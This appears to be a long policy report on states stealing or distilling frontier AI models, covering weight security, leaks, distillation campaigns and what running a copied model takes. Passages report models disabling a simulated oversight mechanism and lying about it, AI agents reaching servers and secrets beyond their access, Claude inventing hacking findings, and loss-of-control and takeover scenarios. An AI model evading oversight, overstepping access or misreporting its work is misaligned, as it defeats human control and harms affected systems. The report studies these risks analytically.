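# When a State Copies a Frontier AI Model: Risky Deployment and the Pressure on Developers to Release Too Early

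## The scenario and the terms it uses

A finished AI model is a set of computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run it. That makes the leading AI companies targets for governments that want their models. A government that copied a model might run it with less care than its developer would. A developer that expects this has a reason to deploy its own model sooner, or with weaker protections, than it otherwise would.

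Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described a stark version of this scenario in September 2021 while answering questions in an online chat. MIRI later published the chat as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can do, and he imagined one that its owner could make more powerful just by adding computing resources. In his story, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each steal a copy of the code. China and Russia "sensibly decide not to run it", but France gives it to three French corporations, and everybody dies. Everybody also dies if the builders foresee this and "push too fast too early" because they fear an arms race.

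In the scenario, most of those who steal the model act responsibly, but one exception is enough to cause a risky deployment. Developers can make the mistake of releasing too early just because they expect a theft, even if none happens. Yudkowsky was describing a way to fail, so citing the scenario as a reason to release early reverses his point.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that whoever builds AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal AGI. His usual example, which he says he does not advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. Pushing too early would then mean attempting such an act with a system that is not ready. A company that releases a chatbot three months early takes a much smaller risk, though it may reason in the same way.

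### Why several thieves are worse than one

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017, lists what a project would need before anyone should trust it with AGI. Much of the list concerns the people in charge, including their trustworthiness, their commitment to the common good, and their grasp of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its makers intend. The rest concerns keeping a lead over less cautious rivals. The project must be able to keep its research closed, have the resources to stay a year or more ahead, and guard its code and any information that would let someone recreate it within about a year. Yudkowsky considered security adequate only if major governments would need an unusual effort to take the work quietly. He wanted the system kept on machines with no internet connection, and guards with security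 clearances in the server room.

The year matters because he expected that, for at least that long, the system would exist but its builders could not yet safely use it for anything decisive. Meanwhile, anyone else with the code could strip out the safety measures and run it at full power. He thought a leak to the whole world during that time would automatically be fatal, and a leak to several major actors, such as state intelligence agencies, would have "an extremely good chance of destroying the world". He wrote that at least one state's leadership would get the alignment question wrong and that "each of them will fear the others".

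He did not discuss the case of a single thief, but both of his reasons get stronger as the number of thieves grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each government holding the code has a 10% chance of misjudging the danger, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 10% with one government and 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, with five. Fear makes their decisions less independent and raises the risk, because a service that would leave the code alone if nobody else had it may run it if it suspects another service is about to. The number of governments with copies could also grow. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky imagined "intelligence agencies stealing copies of the code from other intelligence agencies".

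The worry predates both texts. Readers were already arguing about it in November 2009, when they gathered questions for the *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. One asked what would happen if a government stole nearly finished code and launched it first. Another thought that fear of stolen ideas was typical of cranks, and that powerful organisations would probably not notice AGI coming, which now looks wrong. Someone who worked in computer security answered that foreign governments broke into American companies every day.

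### The chain

Without its ending, the scenario is a chain of five links:

1. A copy gets out. A state steals the model, finds it leaked, forces a company to hand it over, or reproduces its abilities by other means.
2. The state can run it, which takes chips, electricity and engineers.
3. The state runs it with less care than the developer would.
4. The developer's lead shrinks. Lead here means how far the most capable developer is ahead of the next one, in capability or in months.
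5. The developer releases earlier, or with fewer safeguards.

Any of these links can fail. The thief may not have the chips to run the model. A government afraid of losing control of its own system may be more careful than a company competing for customers. The copied model may be out of date within months as the developer moves on, and a developer whose lead has shrunk may still choose not to rush. The evidence is also uneven. Leaks, thefts of trade secrets and large-scale copying through a model's outputs have all happened, but a state running stolen weights from a leading developer has so far appeared only in scenarios. The following sections discuss the links in order.

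### What there is to copy

This report uses "copy" loosely to mean any version of a model's abilities that someone holds outside the developer's control, and "copy-holder" to mean whoever has it. What a copy-holder can do depends a good deal on what it took.

The most complete thing a thief can take is the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model learns from examples. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and run it on their own machines. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on guarded servers, and customers can only send requests and receive answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, by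 the report's estimate, and a thief who takes the weights avoids most of that cost.

*Training secrets* are the code, methods and data used to build a model, as distinct from the finished weights. An example is a company's recipe for teaching a model to program: which exercises to set, how to score the attempts, and what the engineers learned from failed runs. A thief who steals the weights can run the current model, and stealing the secrets as well would help it build the next one. In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed, without any measurement, that if the key ideas leaked from a careful project, someone could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour.

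*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. It doesn't require a break-in. For example, a company might give a competitor's model a million mathematics problems, save the worked answers and train its own model on them. The company's model would then have some of the competitor's mathematical skill, but different weights.

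*Safeguards* are measures that limit the harm a model can do. Developers train some into the model and place others around it. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious because its developer trained it to refuse. If the refusal fails, a separate filter may block the answer, and the company may close the user's account. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained refusal but not the filter or the account checks. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. The same is true of stolen weights.

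*Deployment* means putting a model to use. Deployment is internal when the organisation that holds the model uses it for its own work, as when a company's engineers have a new model write code for its successor. It is public when customers get access, for instance through a phone app. An intelligence service might never deploy a stolen model publicly. A developer can rush internal deployment without outsiders finding out, so release dates alone are a poor guide to how much pressure it is under.

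The *lesser-risk argument* is a developer's claim that it should deploy now because waiting would leave the field to someone more dangerous. The argument depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to the risk that already exists. If a hostile state already runs an equivalent model, a company's release may add little to the danger from that state, but it may still add a lot elsewhere by giving the same abilities to criminals who had no copy. The total risk can be high even when a release adds little to it.

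### Misuse and loss of control

A copied model could do harm because somebody wants it to, or because nobody can stop it.

The first of these is misuse, in which the model works as its user intends. In their review of the evidence, Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers associated with states were already using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. They also report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

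Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the same review, this requires a system with abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A careless holder of a copied model has most influence over the setting, because it decides whether the model runs in a sealed test environment or inside a power grid, whether the model can reach the internet, and what the model may do without asking permission.

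The evidence on loss of control comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues still judged that the systems of the time could not cause a real loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks. That judgement was bound to become outdated quickly, because their evidence stops in December 2025 and their figures show that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

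A state has a selfish reason to fear losing control of a stolen model, since the accident would begin at home. This is presumably why China and Russia leave the code alone in Yudkowsky's story. But a state has no such reason to avoid using the model against an adversary's networks. The argument that other governments don't want a catastrophe either is therefore a fair reply to concerns about loss of control, but does little to address misuse.

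### Two disputed premises

Yudkowsky's ending, in which everybody dies, depends on alignment being very hard. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks the field is not on course for even that. He argues that developers can safely train only systems too weak to be dangerous, so good behaviour has to carry over to a system strong enough to kill everyone, and a failure at that point leaves no second try. He would expect people to solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Copying matters so much to him because a theft could cut those two years to almost nothing.

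Some participants in the 2021 *Discussion* disagreed. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, thought that people could get the valuable uses of AI from systems whose behaviour stays within mathematically proven limits. Yudkowsky replied that theorems about huge arrays of numbers would not reveal what a system was trying to do in the world. An anonymous participant expected designers to catch any tendency to manipulate people while systems were still weak. Yudkowsky replied that a clever enough system would hide it. Experts more broadly also disagree. Bengio and colleagues found that some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

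The other premise is that a thief can make a system lethal just by scaling it up. Yudkowsky imagined China or France rerunning DeepMind's code "with higher bounds on the for loops", meaning the program would repeat its steps more times. One participant objected that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, would not kill anyone however far its owner scaled it up. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that GPT-3, the current version at the time, did not scale in the way he meant. He expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games.

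Language models have since gained a dial of this sort. Developers now let them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on harder problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can therefore get more out of them with plenty of chips, but this falls well short of showing that any setting of the dial is lethal.

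A commenter on the *Discussion* argued that a superhuman AGI in French, Chinese or corporate hands probably could not take over the world unless it was superhuman by a very wide margin. The commenter reasoned that Russia has thousands of geniuses and an army and still could not do it, and that other countries would step in once they saw one country pulling ahead. Someone else cited the conquistadors, who fought among themselves and faced populations at least a thousand times their own number, but won by getting local allies to fight for them. The first commenter thought that was a special case, because long isolation had left one side far behind in technology, and such a gap is harder to open today.

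If Yudkowsky is wrong on both counts, the last step in the chain no longer follows, but most of the earlier steps still do. A state could still use a copied model to break into its rivals' networks, and the developer's lead would still shrink.

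## How copies of AI models get out, and what has been taken so far

An employee took some of Google's training secrets, and people with permission to hold model weights have leaked them. AI companies also report that competitors have sent their models tens of millions of questions in order to copy them. No company or government seems to have publicly confirmed that anyone has broken in and stolen a leading developer's best weights. Stealing those weights would give a state the most complete copy, but there is less public evidence of this than of the other kinds of copying.

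### Stealing the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues explained why a thief would want the weights more than anything else a developer owns. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words, on the estimate they used. A thief would also need chips and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

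A model's files ran to terabytes for the leading models of 2024, so a developer has some chance of noticing when somebody moves them. But customers expect answers at any hour, so the machines that run the model have to take requests from the internet. Yudkowsky wanted an AGI project to keep its system on machines with no connection at all, which a company can't do with a model it sells.

RAND's researchers counted 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to tampering with equipment before delivery and bribing or threatening staff. They compiled the list from the literature and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies and six from government security agencies. They included an attack if they found evidence that it had worked against some real computer system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new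 but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Many of these attacks have only hit other kinds of target.

The experts then estimated which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out, from a hobbyist to a major intelligence service. Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one kind of attacker, and a developer reaches that level when it can probably keep that attacker out.

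| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence service making a routine effort | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
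| SL5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is not enough to stop a state from stealing a model. In 2017, Yudkowsky proposed that major governments should need an unusual effort to steal the work secretly, a standard that corresponds roughly to SL4. RAND's researchers thought that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would take much more investment than developers were on course to make.

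There seems to be no public assessment of where the leading developers fall on this scale in 2026, and they have good reason not to reveal their weaknesses. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest model in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which suggests that Anthropic's security was around SL3 at that time.

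An accident in 2026 gives some indirect evidence about OpenAI's security. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents ran code on 41 production servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and access keys. The episode is closer to an insider attack than to a foreign break-in, because the agents were OpenAI's own. Passwords and keys aren't model weights, but an intruder would collect them on the way to the weights.

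Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, knew of no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, and none seems to have become public in the year since. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The victim may never notice, and a company that does notice may keep quiet.

A government can also order a company on its own territory to hand over the weights, instead of stealing them. This works best for a state that already hosts a leading developer or its data centres, which a state trying to catch up does not.

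### Leaks and open publication

The known leaks of model weights came through people who had permission to have them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove them, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

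In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face and did surprisingly well in tests. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked version was compressed, which reduces the memory a model needs to run and usually lowers its quality a little. RAND cites both episodes to support its statement that there is "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

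A public leak releases the same files a thief would take, but it makes them available to every government and criminal on the same day, while a thief keeps them private. Yudkowsky feared this kind of leak most. Neither of these models was dangerous in the way he had in mind, and Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023.

Open publication gives outsiders the same files with the developer's consent. The developer chooses which model to publish, can test it first, and can keep its best models private. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, and in the same week released GPT-5 without publishing its weights. RAND's researchers note that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it is pointless. A leak happens without the developer's consent and may involve a model it had decided not to publish.

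### The Google insider

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took secrets about AI training rather than a model. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account while dealing with one Chinese technology company and founding another. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

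Economic espionage, under American law, requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the government asked for the theft, so the verdict is not evidence that Beijing ran the operation.

Ding's files would help someone build a data centre to train a competitor to Google's Gemini. That person would still need the chips, money, data and a research team, and could not use the files to run Gemini itself. But such secrets stay useful longer than stolen weights, because knowing how to link thousands of chips helps with every later model.

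### Distillation on a large scale

Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The quarrel is about doing it to a competitor whose terms forbid it.

OpenAI began complaining privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid their origin, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International. According to press reports, the memo was about methods rather than quantities. Lawfare noted that Google disclosed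 an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini in the same month.

On 23 February, Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

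Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the copiers went through resellers, who run large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Each request can look harmless on its own. For example, one prompt of the kind Anthropic kept seeing is just a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The copying was detectable because small variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

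DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind an answer, which is good material for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude mark answers against a scoring guide, so that its own model could practise and learn from the marks, and asked for politically safe ways to respond to questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax was still collecting data for an unreleased model when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

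Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against MiniMax's product plans. It described this evidence without publishing the underlying data, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it argued in the same post that their progress depends "in significant part" on copying, which it said supports the limits on chip exports that it favours. These interests are a reason to be more careful with its conclusion about their progress than with its counts, since Anthropic can see its own traffic.

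In a letter to leading members of the Senate's banking committee on 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign against Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the operators as Alibaba's Qwen lab. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. That is well over the combined total of the three campaigns Anthropic had disclosed in February, so publicity had evidently not ended the practice.

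### The September advisory

The US government's accusations became more specific over time. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote to government departments about "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China, but his memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

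On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had together taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

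The agencies gave unusual detail about each company. They said Moonshot had used GPT-4o data for its Kimi K2 model and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3. They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product, and StepFun had used nine Claude and GPT models to improve its own models' coding. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also accused Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

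The advisory says all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a hedged claim about what officials knew, and it is consistent with the government having ordered the campaigns, approved of them, or only read about them in the news. After Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026, some awareness in Beijing was close to certain. The advisory is therefore evidence that Chinese companies copy American models, but only weak evidence that the Chinese state directs the copying.

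In the section on DeepSeek, the agencies say the company distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3, a general-purpose model, and R1, which it built on V3. But most of the twelve did not exist when V3 and R1 first came out.

| Model | First public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 2025 |
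| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

OpenAI released nothing under the exact names "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", the two remaining entries. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, since the company updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May. That would explain Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, but not GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the agencies gave. Somebody may have merged a list of every model DeepSeek ever queried with a sentence about R1. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the original R1, but the mistake suggests that nobody checked the list very closely.

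Moonshot's list is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. A company can learn from that model without fake accounts, and its capabilities hardly count as the "restricted proprietary" ones that the agencies accuse these companies of extracting.

The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The public numbers are not enough to show whether this is right. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to its technical report, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the share of tokens probably understates distillation's contribution.

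The agencies have a stronger case about cost. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of the whole model.

### What the accused say

Moonshot's defence is based on the short time between the two releases. Fable 5 became public on 1 July 2026 and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

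The accusation against Moonshot is possible even on Xian's dates. Xian is right that nobody trains such a model from scratch in two weeks, but the agencies accuse Moonshot only of using Fable 5 data in K3's training, and a company can add data to a nearly finished model in its last weeks. At the rate Anthropic alleged against Alibaba, one week of questions would yield about 4.5 million exchanges. MiniMax, if Anthropic is right, needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model. Still, the tight schedule limits how much Fable 5 data could have contributed to K3. The question remains open because the agencies' passage on Moonshot gives no number of exchanges and no dates for the Fable 5 extraction.

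Several AI experts quoted by Shen objected on other grounds. They called the charge political, complained that officials had offered no evidence, and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. They may well be right that "theft" is the wrong word for breaking a company's terms of use, but the legal label doesn't change who ends up with which abilities.

Beijing has answered in general terms. In July it said China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The day after the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's AI to "self-reliance" and told Washington to stop its smears. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) noted that neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly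 known, the companies had rebutted any specific allegation. DeepSeek did not immediately reply when Reuters asked it about OpenAI's memo in February. By 18 September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

A company in DeepSeek's position might say nothing whether or not the claim was true, so its silence isn't an admission. Still, several American companies have separately reported the same practice, and Anthropic says industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. It seems well established that large-scale distillation took place, but it is unclear how much it contributed to each Chinese model.

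### Why a distilled model is an imperfect copy

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. A developer that distils its own model can train the new model on all those probabilities. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the new model's, training reduces the sum −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*), which is smallest when the two models agree exactly. An outsider copying the model normally sees only the token it picked. If Claude gave one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, the outsider would have to send the same prompt many times to estimate those probabilities.

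The copier also learns only about the subjects it asks about. Moonshot's campaign concentrated on coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision, so a model trained on the results would pick up little of what Claude knows about medieval law, for example. Developers often hide part of the original model's reasoning, which is presumably why DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reconstruct it. A copier can also question only the models available to customers, while a thief inside the developer's network might get an unreleased one.

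Kratsios conceded much of this in his April memo, writing that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he worried that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

DeepSeek used Claude to score answers from its own model, which could then try a problem in many ways and learn from the attempts that scored well. A model trained this way is not limited to repeating Claude's answers, and it might even overtake Claude in some narrow skill. The company also ends up with a model that its own engineers built and know how to improve, unlike a thief who has only the weights.

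Distillation mostly doesn't copy a model's safeguards. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told Congress in June that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) makes the same claim without qualification. Anthropic says only that such models are "unlikely to retain" the protections. This seems more accurate, because a copier that collected Claude's refusals along with its answers would teach its model to refuse some of the same requests, and a developer can always add its own safeguards. A later section examines whether Chinese developers do so.

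Meserole was also concerned about the copier publishing its model. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, and the agencies say that it used Claude and GPT-5 to make its models better at software engineering. If they are right, some of that skill may already be in weights that any government can download.

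## What a state can do with a copied model

A state that has stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run them, software to handle requests, engineers, and a program that connects the model to other tools. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, called such extras "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That is true of a hacking campaign against a few dozen targets, but uses such as reading a whole country's messages or speeding up AI research take so many chips that the state could still fall well short of what it wanted.

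### Chips, software and tools

While a model is answering, its weights normally sit in the memory of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 GB of memory, so a state would need at least 13 of them to hold the model. Each conversation in progress takes additional memory, and H100s usually come eight to a server, so 16 is a more realistic minimum.

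Kimi K3 is a good check on this arithmetic, because Moonshot published its weights in July 2026 and several companies have described running it. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which take up half a byte each. The files come to about 1.56 TB, which would fill the memory of 20 H100s. Hyperstack, a cloud company, used 32 H100s for $64 an hour, and K3 was taking requests eleven minutes after the software started. AMD (2026) needed only eight of its own chips, because each has much more memory.

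Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators, twice what Hyperstack used, because this is more efficient. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", about 16 of which process each token, and spreading them over many closely linked chips lets each chip serve more users at once. This matters a great deal to a company selling answers to the public, but an intelligence service attacking one foreign ministry can tolerate a less efficient set-up.

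Lambda, another cloud company, ran K3 on 16 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The table shows how many instances (separately running copies of a model) would fit on 100,000 accelerators if a state used them for nothing else.

| Set-up | Accelerators per instance | Instances on 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte each, weights only | 13 H100s | 7,692 |
| K3 as Lambda ran it | 16 B200s | 6,250 |
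| K3 as Hyperstack ran it | 32 H100s | 3,125 |
| K3 as Moonshot recommends | 64 | 1,562 |

One instance can serve many requests at once. Lambda's handled 32 at a time and wrote about 298 tokens a second in total, or around 19 million words a day. At 32 requests each, 6,250 instances would handle 200,000 requests at once. Weaker chips would be slower, but even the bottom row of the table is a lot of capacity for a spy agency.

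The software may take more effort than the chips. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the makers of SGLang, a free program for running models, had to rework it with help from Moonshot and Nvidia because K3's design didn't fit so many of its assumptions. Someone who stole Claude's weights would get no help from Anthropic and, without its serving code, would have to work out how the parts fit together. But the thief may well have that code. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Banerjee points out that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too.

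A model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, engineers add a *harness*, a program that gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes, shows it the results and repeats. Moonshot warns that the output of its model K3 can become very unstable if the harness doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. But a compatible harness doesn't have to come from the model's developer. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with a simple one called mini-SWE-agent.

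### Which uses need the most chips

Hacking with a copied model takes few resources. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, and that a full attempt cost about £65. A thousand attempts would cost about £65,000, which is trivial for a state.

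Woodward and Rogoyski also describe a real campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though it invented some of its findings, so people had to check them. The group used Claude through Anthropic's own service. With its own copy, it could have continued without Anthropic being able to see it or cut it off.

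A thief's gain also depends on how much better the stolen model is than one it could download. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared K3 with leading closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. On a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results are a fair guide to what a thief would get. Any state could download K3 later that month, so this gap is roughly what stealing a better model would have added to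 its hacking ability.

Weapons research doesn't seem to need many instances of a model either. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found that a Chinese military laboratory asked for just sixteen H100 chips in May 2025. It planned to use them with two fairly small Chinese language models to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. A better model could give the scientists better advice, but they would still need materials, laboratories and tests, and simulating a nuclear explosion would still require supercomputers.

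The number of chips needed for intelligence analysis depends on how much the state wants to read. In Lambda's test, one instance of K3 read about 77 million words a day while writing its answers, so a handful of instances could get through a ministry's stolen email. Reading everything a billion people write, at 1,000 words per person per day, would take about 13,000 instances and more than 200,000 B200s. A sensible government would use a small model to pick out the suspicious messages and send only those to the large one.

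A shortage of chips would limit a state most if it used the copied model to speed up its own AI research. It would need chips to run instances that write code and suggest ideas, and more chips to test those ideas, because researchers learn what works mainly by training models and measuring the results. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, makes the same point about the search for better algorithms. Suppose a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, and a stolen model makes the coding five times faster. The project then takes 0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.5 = 0.6 of its original time, so it runs only about 1.7 times faster overall.

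The model can also help the state get more out of the chips it has. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run.

### How many chips China has

Anthropic's paper cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate comes from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). McGuire multiplied the number of chips he expected each company to make by the power of each chip. The 4% is his high estimate, which assumes Huawei would make two million chips in 2026. With one million, which he thought more likely, the figure is under 3%. McGuire was arguing that American export controls work and should stay, so the higher figure supports his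 case less.

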